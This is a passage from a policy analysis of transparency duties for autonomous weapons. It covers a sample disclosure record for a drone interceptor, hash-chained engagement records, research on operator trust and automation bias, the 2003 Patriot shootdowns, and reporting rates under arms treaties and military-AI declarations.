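### A sample disclosure record

A hypothetical weapon can show what a workable duty might look like. Suppose a state rates a drone interceptor at an air base as moderate-risk. The interceptor may engage only small uncrewed aircraft within three kilometres of the base, for up to four hours per activation and with at most six engagements. Engineers have flown civilian drones into the area 1,200 times to test whether the interceptor would wrongly engage them. It did so once in 1,000 trials in clear weather and five times in 200 trials in rain.

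| Line of the record | Operators and commanders | Own reviewers | Other states | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target profile | Full description | Description and exact thresholds | "Small uncrewed aircraft" | "Small uncrewed aircraft" |
| Limits on use | All | All | Area only | Area only, as a no-fly notice |
| Civilian drones wrongly engaged | Rates for clear weather and rain | Data from every trial | Both rates | Both rates |
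| Hostile drones missed | Rates for clear weather and rain | Data from every trial | Nothing | Nothing |
| Software changes | Current version and what is new | Full history | Notice of each new review | Nothing |
| Source code and training data | Nothing | Inspection at the manufacturer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Way to stop the weapon | Procedure | Procedure and test results | Confirmation that one exists | Contact point for emergencies |
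| Records of engagements | Those from their own unit | All | Sealed, except to investigators | Yearly number of accidents |

The state should report the error rates for rain and clear weather separately. The combined rate is 0.5% (6 in 1,200), but the system is 25 times as likely to engage a civilian drone in rain (2.5%) as in clear weather (0.1%). A crew that knew only the combined rate would trust the weapon too much in rain. A commander who knew both rates could require human confirmation of each target when it rains.

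Reviewers need the results of each trial because five errors are too few for a precise estimate. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate in rain would run from about 0.8% to 5.7%. Reviewers would also want to check whether all five errors happened on one day or with one model of drone, which might point to a single fault that engineers could fix.

Some details of how a weapon functions have to stay secret even though they seem harmless. If a weapon is limited to six engagements, for example, an attacker who knew this could send seven drones. The exact area where the weapon operates is safer to publish, and residents need to know it to stay away.

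The record might be useful to other governments even if they could not check these figures, because an accident could expose a false statement and embarrass the state that made it. The record would also let them compare the weapon with others in the same tier. If one state rates an interceptor with a 2.5% error rate as moderate-risk and another rates a similar one as low-risk, they can ask the second state why.

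### Sealed engagement records

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to make records checkable without making them public. The weapon's owner would record each engagement and publish a cryptographic hash of the record, but only investigators would see the record itself.

A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash.

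For the interceptor, the record might include the sensor data, the software version, the limits in force, the operator's actions and the time. Soon after an engagement, a computer at the base calculates the record's hash and the state publishes it. Suppose the interceptor destroys a farmer's drone and the farmer's government complains. The owner gives the record to investigators, who calculate its hash again. If the result matches the published hash, nobody has altered the record since the state published the hash. If it doesn't match, the owner has to explain the difference.

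The simple version is weak when records are short and standardised. Suppose each record contained only the minute of the engagement, one of 1,000 map squares and one of ten target types. There would be 1,440 × 1,000 × 10 = 14.4 million possible records for each day. An enemy could calculate the hashes of them all on an ordinary computer and see which matched. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before calculating the hash, and revealing the number only to investigators.

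A state might also try to remove an embarrassing record and its hash. Linking the hashes makes this harder:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ, sₙ)

H is the hash function, rₙ is the new record, sₙ is its random number and hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash. Each hash depends on the one before it, so removing or changing an old record would cause a mismatch with all the later hashes.

Publishing a hash after each engagement would show an enemy how often the weapon fires. The state could instead publish one hash a day, including on days when the weapon does not fire, but somebody would then have up to a day to alter the record before its hash became public.

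A hash can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that the sensors worked, the recorder captured everything, or the crew entered every engagement. To check those things, investigators would have to compare the records with other evidence, such as ammunition stocks, wreckage, witness accounts and a neighbour's radar data.

Investigators would also need a right to see the data. If they all worked for the state that fired the weapon, a sealed record could help them resist pressure from their commanders but would do little to convince anyone abroad. States could give an outside body the right to open records after a credible complaint, but the state holding a record could still refuse or say it had lost the file. A published hash of the file would at least make it difficult to pretend the file had never existed.

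The scheme suits moderate-risk weapons fairly well. It requires little beyond storage and careful procedures, and most of the records would stay sealed permanently. States could do the same for test results by publishing a hash of the complete test file when they approve a weapon. After an accident, investigators could then check whether the owner had known about the fault.

### Secrecy and its limits

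Armed forces worry most that disclosure would help enemies devise countermeasures. This is a strong objection to publishing thresholds, engagement limits or the radio frequencies a sensor relies on. It is a much weaker objection to informing operators and reviewers, who already work under secrecy rules, although every additional reader makes a leak a little more likely.

For outsiders, the sample record separates two kinds of mistake. The rate at which the interceptor misses hostile drones stays secret because it would help an attacker decide how many to send. The rate at which it engages civilian drones matters mostly to civilians and is less useful to an attacker, though one might choose a rainy day in the hope that the crew has switched to slower, manual confirmation. A detailed account of what the weapon treats as civilian would be more dangerous, because an enemy could use it to disguise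 attack drones as farming drones, which would also make real farming drones more likely to draw fire.

Secrecy often protects less than its defenders hope, because an enemy can fly cheap drones at a base and watch which ones the system shoots down, or take apart a captured interceptor. But learning this way takes time and money, and a delay of a few months can matter in a war. A state could therefore reasonably publish its figures later than it gives them to its own reviewers, or suspend publication during a conflict, as long as it kept the records and released the figures afterwards.

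Manufacturers, by contrast, worry that a competitor who obtained their source code and training data, which may have taken years to develop, could copy the product. The sample record does not disclose either to other states or the public. It describes how the weapon behaves, which a competitor could partly learn by watching a demonstration.

Reviewers may still need to inspect the code or the data. A government can write a right to inspect them into the purchase contract, with penalties for leaks, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs. Turkey's statement concerns what the experts' report requires of states, so it does not stop a government from demanding information from its supplier. A small country buying from a large foreign company may have to accept less access. It could then test the weapon itself, or buy a different one if it can't get enough information to complete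 its review.

The remaining objection is technical, because a learned model may contain millions of numerical settings and often nobody can fully explain why it produced a particular output. Turkey told the experts on 3 September that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise". Pakistan agreed that nobody could achieve absolute predictability, but replied that people can anticipate a system's behaviour and effects only if it is predictable. Pakistan, Austria and Belgium were willing to accept a qualifier.

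The disagreement was therefore smaller than it sounded. A transparency duty can require the owner to report what the model did in tests, under which conditions, and how often it was wrong, without requiring a complete explanation of every output. There is a precedent in medicine, where doctors have long prescribed some drugs because trials had shown what they do, even though nobody fully understood how they worked.

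Trials are less reassuring for weapons than for medical treatments, because an enemy may study the trials and look for gaps. Test results also apply only to conditions similar to those in the tests. If engineers tried the interceptor in sun and rain but never in snow, its record has to show that, and the commander should not use automatic mode in snow. If nobody can list the conditions that matter, as with a weapon that searches a crowded town, even thousands of successful trials may not justify a moderate-risk rating.

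If a model keeps learning after approval, its old test results come from a version that no longer exists. The owner would have to freeze the model between reviews or retest it after each change. Freezing it is much simpler for a moderate-risk weapon, and it lets the crew train on the same version they will use.

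## Whether understanding a weapon helps people control it

A crew that trains on the same version of a weapon it will later use should understand the weapon better. The case for a transparency tier depends on the assumption that better understanding also gives people better control, for instance by helping them notice that the weapon has selected the wrong target. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption, mostly on students who direct simulated vehicles. There is also evidence from war. US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and several inquiries examined what the crews had understood.

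### What operators do with more information

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes three levels of information a machine can show its operator. Level 1 is what the machine is doing and plans to do. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it has considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. A drone interceptor might show at level 1 that it is about to engage an object, at level 2 that the object's speed and radio signal match those of a hostile drone, and at level 3 that the match is only 70% certain.

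Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested these levels on college students. The students played the operator of several kinds of unmanned vehicle on military missions. Software suggested plans, and the students chose which to carry out. The software showed them level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. With all three, they were best at accepting the software's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. They took no longer to respond and did not report a heavier workload.

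Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. According to Chen and colleagues, participants again did best with the most information, but this time they responded more slowly. In a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, participants did a task closer to air defence, classifying targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors made their classifications more accurate but slower, and added to their workload.

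More detail can also do harm. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and a program called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants chose better routes and were less likely to accept recommendations complacently. When it also gave the age of the fog report, participants did about as badly as with no reason, and trusted RoboLeader more than those who saw only the reason.

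The age of a fog report matters because the fog may have lifted, but participants had no easy way to work out what an hour-old report meant for their route. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, RoboLeader's reasons brought little benefit to anyone and seemed to make people prone to complacency perform worse. These results suggest that a weapon's manual should pair an error rate with an instruction, such as when a person must confirm each target.

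Some of these studies measured understanding but not control. In one, participants watched for threats in a simulated infantry mission while a robot carried supplies alongside them, and they had no way to correct the robot. They understood its reasons and predicted its behaviour better when its display included predictions, but the type of display accounted for only about 6 to 10% of the variation in understanding and trust scores. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies built on the same model, also found benefits for performance, though trust stopped rising once the display showed uncertainty. This is probably a good result, because operators shouldn't always trust a machine more when they learn that it is unsure.

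The evidence therefore favours giving operators reasons and predictions, at least when they have time to choose between plans. But it comes largely from one group of researchers. Chen helped design the model, co-wrote the Mercado study and reviewed the results. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, treats transparency as the operator's awareness of what a system does, decides and intends. By that standard, on-screen explanations make a system transparent only once the operator has taken them in, which is a stricter test than the UN experts' phrase "can be understood".

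### Knowing about AI and deferring to it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

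Horowitz and Kahn expected a little knowledge to be more dangerous than none. They combined quiz answers, programming experience and familiarity with AI into a single score. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest score changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest.

This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence for transparency than it looks. A participant who changed a wrong answer to a right one counted the same as one who did the opposite, so the fall from 25% to 16% does not show that the better-informed people made fewer mistakes. The score also measured general knowledge of AI, and someone could know a lot about machine learning without knowing why a particular air-defence radar confuses aircraft with missiles.

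In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured mistakes, using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all these trials, including those with correct advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

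The cadets were not noticeably better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because Kahn and colleagues describe counting only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. Some of the apparent rejections may therefore be cases in which a participant kept an answer that the AI had agreed with.

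The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but this may not be why they made fewer mistakes. In the statistical model, a participant's AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. Military training or West Point's selection of students might explain the difference. The newer experiment confirms that people sometimes follow a machine against evidence they can see, but gives little support to the idea that general knowledge of AI prevents this.

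The cadets did respond to one kind of information that a transparency rule could provide. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Ideally, a weapon's crew would use a test record as the cadets did. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so paying attention to it changed how much the cadets relied on the advice without making them more accurate.

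Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to check a machine's output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This agrees with the RoboLeader results. For a weapon, it favours a display that helps the crew test the classification over one that merely justifies it. Such a display might show the object's actual speed and height.

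### What the Patriot crews could see

A Patriot battery uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and a computer to classify them. An operator has to authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base, and both airmen died.

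The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) shows that the battery crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The crew had not loaded the codes for one of the two signals that could have identified the Tornado as friendly. The other signal failed because of a fault in the aircraft, and the airmen had no warning of the fault either. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army analysis, adds that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's identification system worked. If the battery crew had known this, it would have been more likely to override the computer.

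The crew also didn't know enough about how the computer classified objects. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, writes that a series of Army tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but that this information never reached operator training or operating procedures.

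The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments. Either way, waiting would have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody died. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft.

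After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, with the computers still in automatic mode, so that they could check again before anything fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this arrangement failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but because the computers were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found an American F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

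According to an official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had reported the incoming missile. Ding writes that Patriot radars operating close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the same interference caused both reports, so the second did not independently confirm the first.

Some soldiers knew that the screens could be wrong. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), by Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, describes operators who saw false missile tracks and wondered whether they were real. Operators can't identify the false tracks just by knowing that a system sometimes shows them, and a crew that ignored every suspicious track would eventually ignore a real missile.

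An error rate alone would not have solved this problem, because a crew also has to know how many friendly aircraft are in the area before it can judge an alarm. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a period with some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Even if Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate) and had recognised all nine real missiles, it would have produced 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1 false alarms on average, so about 31% of its alarms (4.1 out of 13.1) would have been false.

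### Who needed to know, and when

The crews were not always the people who could have made the best use of the missing information.

| What people did not know or take into account | Who could have used it | What they could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for Iraq | Planners before the war | Narrowed the target profile |
| Returning aircraft could meet those criteria | Planners of flight routes | Kept the routes away from Patriot batteries |
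| Radars close together could produce false missiles | Commanders who placed the batteries | Moved the radars apart, or asked for confirmation from another kind of sensor |
| A ready launcher would fire immediately in automatic mode | The officer at battalion headquarters | Changed the mode before giving the order |

Most of these people had days or years to act. Transparency would probably have helped them more than a better explanation on the crew's screen, because they could have changed the situation in which the crew had to decide. The last row is the clearest case for giving information to users. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. A label next to the command warning that the launchers would fire at once might have saved the pilot.

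Ding looks further back, to the design of the software. The contractor left most testing with users until development was nearly complete, when it was too late to change the basic design. Ding finds a similar problem behind the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988, when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system supplied correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. An engineer had argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves during combat.

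Transparency is also useful after an accident, though in 2003 it was slow and incomplete. The British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries, and it recommended specific changes to aircraft and procedures. According to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database, the F/A-18 pilot's family waited more than 20 months for the US military to release its report. The published summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft.

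### What information cannot supply

Reading additional information may use up some of the time a crew has. The participants in the Stowers experiment could safely respond more slowly because no missile was approaching. If a Patriot crew has ten seconds, an explanation that takes four seconds to read leaves six for everything else.

Understanding a weapon also doesn't give people the authority to stop it, or take it away from those who shouldn't have it. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, the batteries launched no more missiles during the war. The restriction prevented further mistakes without anyone having to understand the software better. It also practically took Patriot out of the fight, which might have been disastrous if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles.

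A crew also has to be willing to overrule the machine. The Tornado appeared on the screen as a missile heading for the crew itself. Holding fire against a real missile could get the soldiers killed, while firing on a false alarm could kill somebody else. The Army's slogans also encouraged them to fire. An officer who intervenes needs to know that the Army will accept an occasional wrong decision to hold fire, and a manual can't provide that assurance.

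Patriot's history also shows the risk of leaving standards of control undefined. Hawley writes that US air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody clearly defined. In practice, officials could consider it met if somebody was sitting at the control station. Yet, as Hawley puts it, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Project Ploughshares' requirement that control over lower-risk weapons "must be clear" could be interpreted just as loosely.

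### From the laboratory to weapons that act in seconds

The laboratory results apply fairly well to decisions people make before activating a weapon. An officer who chooses where a loitering munition should search has a task much like the one Mercado's students had, who compared plans and had time to read the software's explanations. However, the officer is under greater stress, and a mistake would have worse consequences.

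The results are much less informative about a ship's gun or a missile battery in automatic mode. In the aircraft-recognition experiments, participants looked at a picture and gave their own answer before receiving advice. The Patriot crew saw a symbol that represented the computer's conclusion, and had no picture to compare it with. People in that position have less reason to disagree, so real crews may defer more often than the participants did.

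The experimental AI was also wrong about half the time, whereas a usable weapon rarely makes mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Crews may therefore monitor a more reliable weapon less closely. The experiment was also brief. The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, whereas a general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described air defence as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

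Military training, by contrast, seems to reduce mistakes, since the cadets made fewer than civilians. But cadets are not experienced operators, and they faced no danger. The closest evidence comes from Patriot. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of upgraded software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

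That experience suggests judging whether transparency has worked by how a crew performs rather than by whether it has read the manual. An examiner could insert false targets into an exercise without warning and count how often the crew stops the weapon in time. If a well-informed crew still fails because the weapon fires too quickly, a longer manual won't help, and the state would have to narrow the target profile, keep friendly and civilian aircraft away, or leave automatic mode off.

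## How binding and voluntary arms measures have worked

A state that narrows a weapon's target profile or leaves its automatic mode off gives up some military capability. Earlier arms agreements provide less clear evidence than one might expect that states would do this more readily under a binding rule than under a recommendation.

The CCW has tried both approaches. It has binding technical rules for landmines and voluntary best practice for preventing unexploded munitions.

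### Binding standards for mines

Amended Protocol II, which the CCW's parties adopted in 1996, restricts how armed forces use mines, booby-traps and similar devices. It also sets technical standards in an annex, which is as binding as the rest of the protocol. Unlike the separate Mine Ban Convention of 1997, it does not ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

To make anti-personnel mines easier to find, one standard requires each to give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron in a single lump. Another requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each of these mines also needs a back-up that disables it, for instance when its battery runs down. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. If 10% of the self-destruct mechanisms fail, and the back-ups fail independently,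 the back-ups can fail in at most 1% of mines, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

An engineer can test a mine against these numbers without deciding what a word like "clear" means. But the protocol is much looser about scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Parties could also postpone complying with some of the standards for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force in 1998, and China and Pakistan did. States accepted precise binding numbers partly because the numbers did not cover every mine and some states could comply later.

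The parties must report each year on matters such as training, legislation and the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, but nobody inspects the mines. The CCW's *Final document* (2025) from the protocol's annual conference lists reports from 68 of the 107 parties, or 64%. Five of the 68 withheld all or part of their report from the other parties.

Filing a report is weak evidence of compliance. Russia and Ukraine both filed their reports in March 2025, three years into a war that has left large areas of Ukraine mined. The reports do not show whether either army marked and recorded its minefields as the protocol requires.

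Israel filed in January 2025. Four months earlier, thousands of pagers packed with explosives had blown up in Lebanon, in an operation that Israel's prime minister acknowledged approving. Boillot (2024) argued in *Article 36 statement delivered by Laura Boillot, CCW Meeting of State Parties* that the attacks appear to violate the protocol, which prohibits booby-traps built to look like harmless portable objects. The protocol has no independent body to decide whether she is right.

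The more ambitious Mine Ban Convention has come under greater strain. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) records grave breaches from Ukraine's use of anti-personnel mines, and Ukraine's unlawful attempt to suspend its obligations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention, but that November all five were still parties to Amended Protocol II and had filed their reports for the year. A moderate binding rule may therefore last longer than a ban when states feel threatened, though it demands less of them.

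### Binding clean-up and voluntary prevention

Protocol V, which the CCW's parties adopted in 2003, covers explosive remnants of war, meaning munitions that failed to explode or that armed forces abandoned. Once active hostilities end, each party must clear the territory it controls. A party that fired munitions into territory it does not control must help with money, equipment or experts, "where feasible". Parties must also record what they fired and where, as far as practicable, and give that information to whoever controls the area.

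The protocol encourages states to prevent duds but does not require them to, and it sets no maximum failure rate. Its technical annex suggests quality control in factories, live-fire tests in a range of conditions, careful storage and proper training. This combination of binding and voluntary measures is fairly close to the Ploughshares proposal for low-risk weapons, which would add voluntary best practice to a binding requirement of human control.

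There is little evidence that the voluntary annex has changed how states make or buy munitions. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Protocol V National Annual Reports Analysis* (2023) summarises states' reports on prevention, in which some listed national rules on manufacturing, storing and transferring munitions, and one planned to put more emphasis on buying "less sensitive" ammunition. The national rules may be older than the protocol, and the summary gives no failure rates to show whether fewer munitions now fail.

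The same analysis describes a state whose explosive remnants predated the protocol. The main clean-up duty did not cover old remnants, so the state regarded its clearance work as entirely voluntary, but it still reported on the work. States often have their own reasons to clear such remnants from their land.

The binding parts are not much better documented. *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (Abubakar and Bilgeri, 2025) describes annual reporting as an obligation, yet only 59 of the 99 parties had reported on 2024. Seventeen parties have reported every year since joining, and 24 have never reported.

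Disputes over compliance have not been resolved under either Protocol V or the mine protocol. The CCW's *Summary of discussions on issues related to compliance with provisions of Protocol V* (2023) records that delegations called on Russia to respect the protocol in Ukraine. The conference's president circulated the summary on his own responsibility because the parties could not agree on it. UNODA lists a similar president's paper from 2022 on the mine protocol. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the CCW's parties held their main annual meeting informally in 2024 after Russia demanded restrictions on observers. In *Obstacles to the Implementation of the CCW* (2024), the Ukrainian government complained that Russia's conduct had prevented substantial discussion of implementation.

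A year later, the parties to both protocols failed to adopt even an agenda for their conferences. The CCW's *Final document* (2025) from the Protocol V conference also records that the meeting did not consider the experts' report containing the reporting figures. Requiring consensus makes it hard for parties to declare a violation as well as to adopt a rule.

The CCW also has a general compliance report, based on a 2006 conference decision rather than a treaty article. According to the CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024), 44% of parties (55 of 126) submitted one in 2024, and the average since 2007 is 38%. The average reporting rate for Protocol V is about 60%. Since states file these reports in the same forum and often through the same ministries, the gap is some of the better evidence that a treaty duty makes reporting more likely.

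However, the gap varies from year to year. In 2023 it was only about four percentage points (46 of 97 parties under Protocol V, against 55 of 126 for the general report), although the Protocol V count stopped in August and missed later reports. The general report also goes to states that never joined the protocols, and those that did join may see little point in filling in another form. Of the 55 states that filed it in 2024, 49 reported no change in the section on spreading information about the convention.

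### The UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asks states to report each year their exports and imports of small arms and of seven categories of major weapons, including tanks, warships and combat aircraft. The resolution of December 2025, which UNODA (2026) quotes in its latest request for reports, only "calls upon" states to take part. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2013, each party "shall submit annually" a report on much the same trade. Both reports are due by 31 May, and a state may submit the same information for both.

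*Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by the treaty's secretariat, shows that by late August 2026 states had submitted 70 of the 115 reports due on transfers in 2025, or 61%. For the Register, it lists "68 + 4", apparently 68 reports in the Register's database and four more on the UN disarmament office's website. Those 72 reports would represent 37% of the UN's 193 members. The treaty therefore has a much higher reporting rate but about the same number of reports. Many of the reports are also the same, since 41 of the treaty's 70 were passed on to the UN disarmament office.

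This table gives the latest figures for each kind of report.

| Report | Basis | States reporting | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amended Protocol II, 2025 | Treaty duty | 68 of 107 parties | 64% |
| Protocol V, 2025 | Treaty duty | 59 of 99 parties | 60% |
| Arms Trade Treaty, for 2025 | Treaty duty | 70 of 115 due | 61% |
| General CCW compliance, 2024 | Conference decision | 55 of 126 parties | 44% |
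| UN Register, for 2025 | Request | 72 of 193 UN members | 37% |
| UN small arms programme, 2024 | Political commitment | 100 of 193 UN members | 52% |

The small arms programme in the last row is an exception to the pattern. It is a UN plan of action against the illicit trade, not a treaty, but UNODA counts reports from 96 countries in 2020, 90 in 2022 and 100 in 2024. States report only every two years, which may help keep participation up.

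Which states take part also matters more than how many. UNODA estimates that the voluntary Register captures around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. UNODA runs the Register and has some reason to present it favourably, but its point about large exporters is a good one. The treaty does not bind Russia, which never signed it, or the United States, which signed but announced in 2019 that it would not join. France is a party and one of the largest exporters, but it had not filed its report for 2024 four months after the deadline (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025, *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*).

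Making the report compulsory has not kept participation high. Nijs shows that the treaty's reporting rate fell from 87% for 2015 to 69% for 2024. The rate for 2025 is 61% so far and will probably rise as late reports arrive, but the rate for 2015 was already 72% at the same stage. Fewer states now report to the Register too, down from more than 100 in a typical year in the early 2000s.

Much of the decline in reporting under the treaty comes from newer members. The ATT Secretariat calculated that 83% of the 61 states whose reports were due for 2015 had reported for 2024. At the time, 77 of 113 states had reported in total, so only about half of the later joiners had done so.

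The treaty also lets states leave out information that is commercially sensitive or affects national security, and keep whole reports from the public. States withheld 8% of reports for 2015 and 30% for 2025 from the public. Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) found that 68% of parties had reported on 2024 by its cut-off date, but only 23% had done so in enough detail to be meaningfully transparent.

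Stohl and Bramlett note that the United Kingdom reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021, although it was among the world's ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s. They also cite Botswana, which wrote that its imports came from "[v]arious" states. If states had an equally loose duty to explain how an autonomous weapon functions, a state might write only "radar".

### Weapons reviews

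Article 36 of Additional Protocol I has required reviews of new weapons since the late 1970s and now binds more than 170 states. Published lists from the past decade usually name only about 20 states with a known review procedure. The true number could be considerably higher, because there is no official register and states don't have to publish their reviews or disclose that they conduct them.

Neglect only partly explains the low number. Many parties develop no weapons, and some may assume that the seller has reviewed the weapons they buy. This is a poor excuse, because the duty also covers weapons a party acquires, and a buyer may plan to use them in different surroundings.

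It is also hard to credit the binding rule for these reviews, because Sweden and the United States both set up review procedures in 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. The United States never joined the protocol and still reviews its weapons. Some later reviewers probably did start because of Article 36.

### Voluntary measures on military AI

In 2019 the CCW's parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also call for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment, and restate the duty to review new weapons.

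The principles do not require reporting. Some governments later described how they applied the principles, but nobody independently checked these accounts. Several of the same ideas reappear in the 2026 elements, so the principles have influenced later diplomacy, but it is unknown whether they have influenced any weapon.

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more practical. The United States published a first version in February 2023 and a revised one that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan, but not China, Russia or India. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of their weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their service lives, train users to understand the systems' limits, and be able to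 switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration also calls for transparency within each state, whose defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind its military AI systems. This provision gives other governments and the public no information. Much of the declaration resembles the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so the United States was largely promising to do what its own policy already required. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups to share experience, but none of them has to submit evidence of what it has done.

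The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM.

| Summit | Text | Who endorsed it | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
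| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

The Hague text mostly invited states to develop national strategies and continue discussions. The Seoul text was more specific about human involvement, legal reviews and risk assessment. In A Coruña, states affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, thorough testing and, where security allows, exchanges about national oversight.

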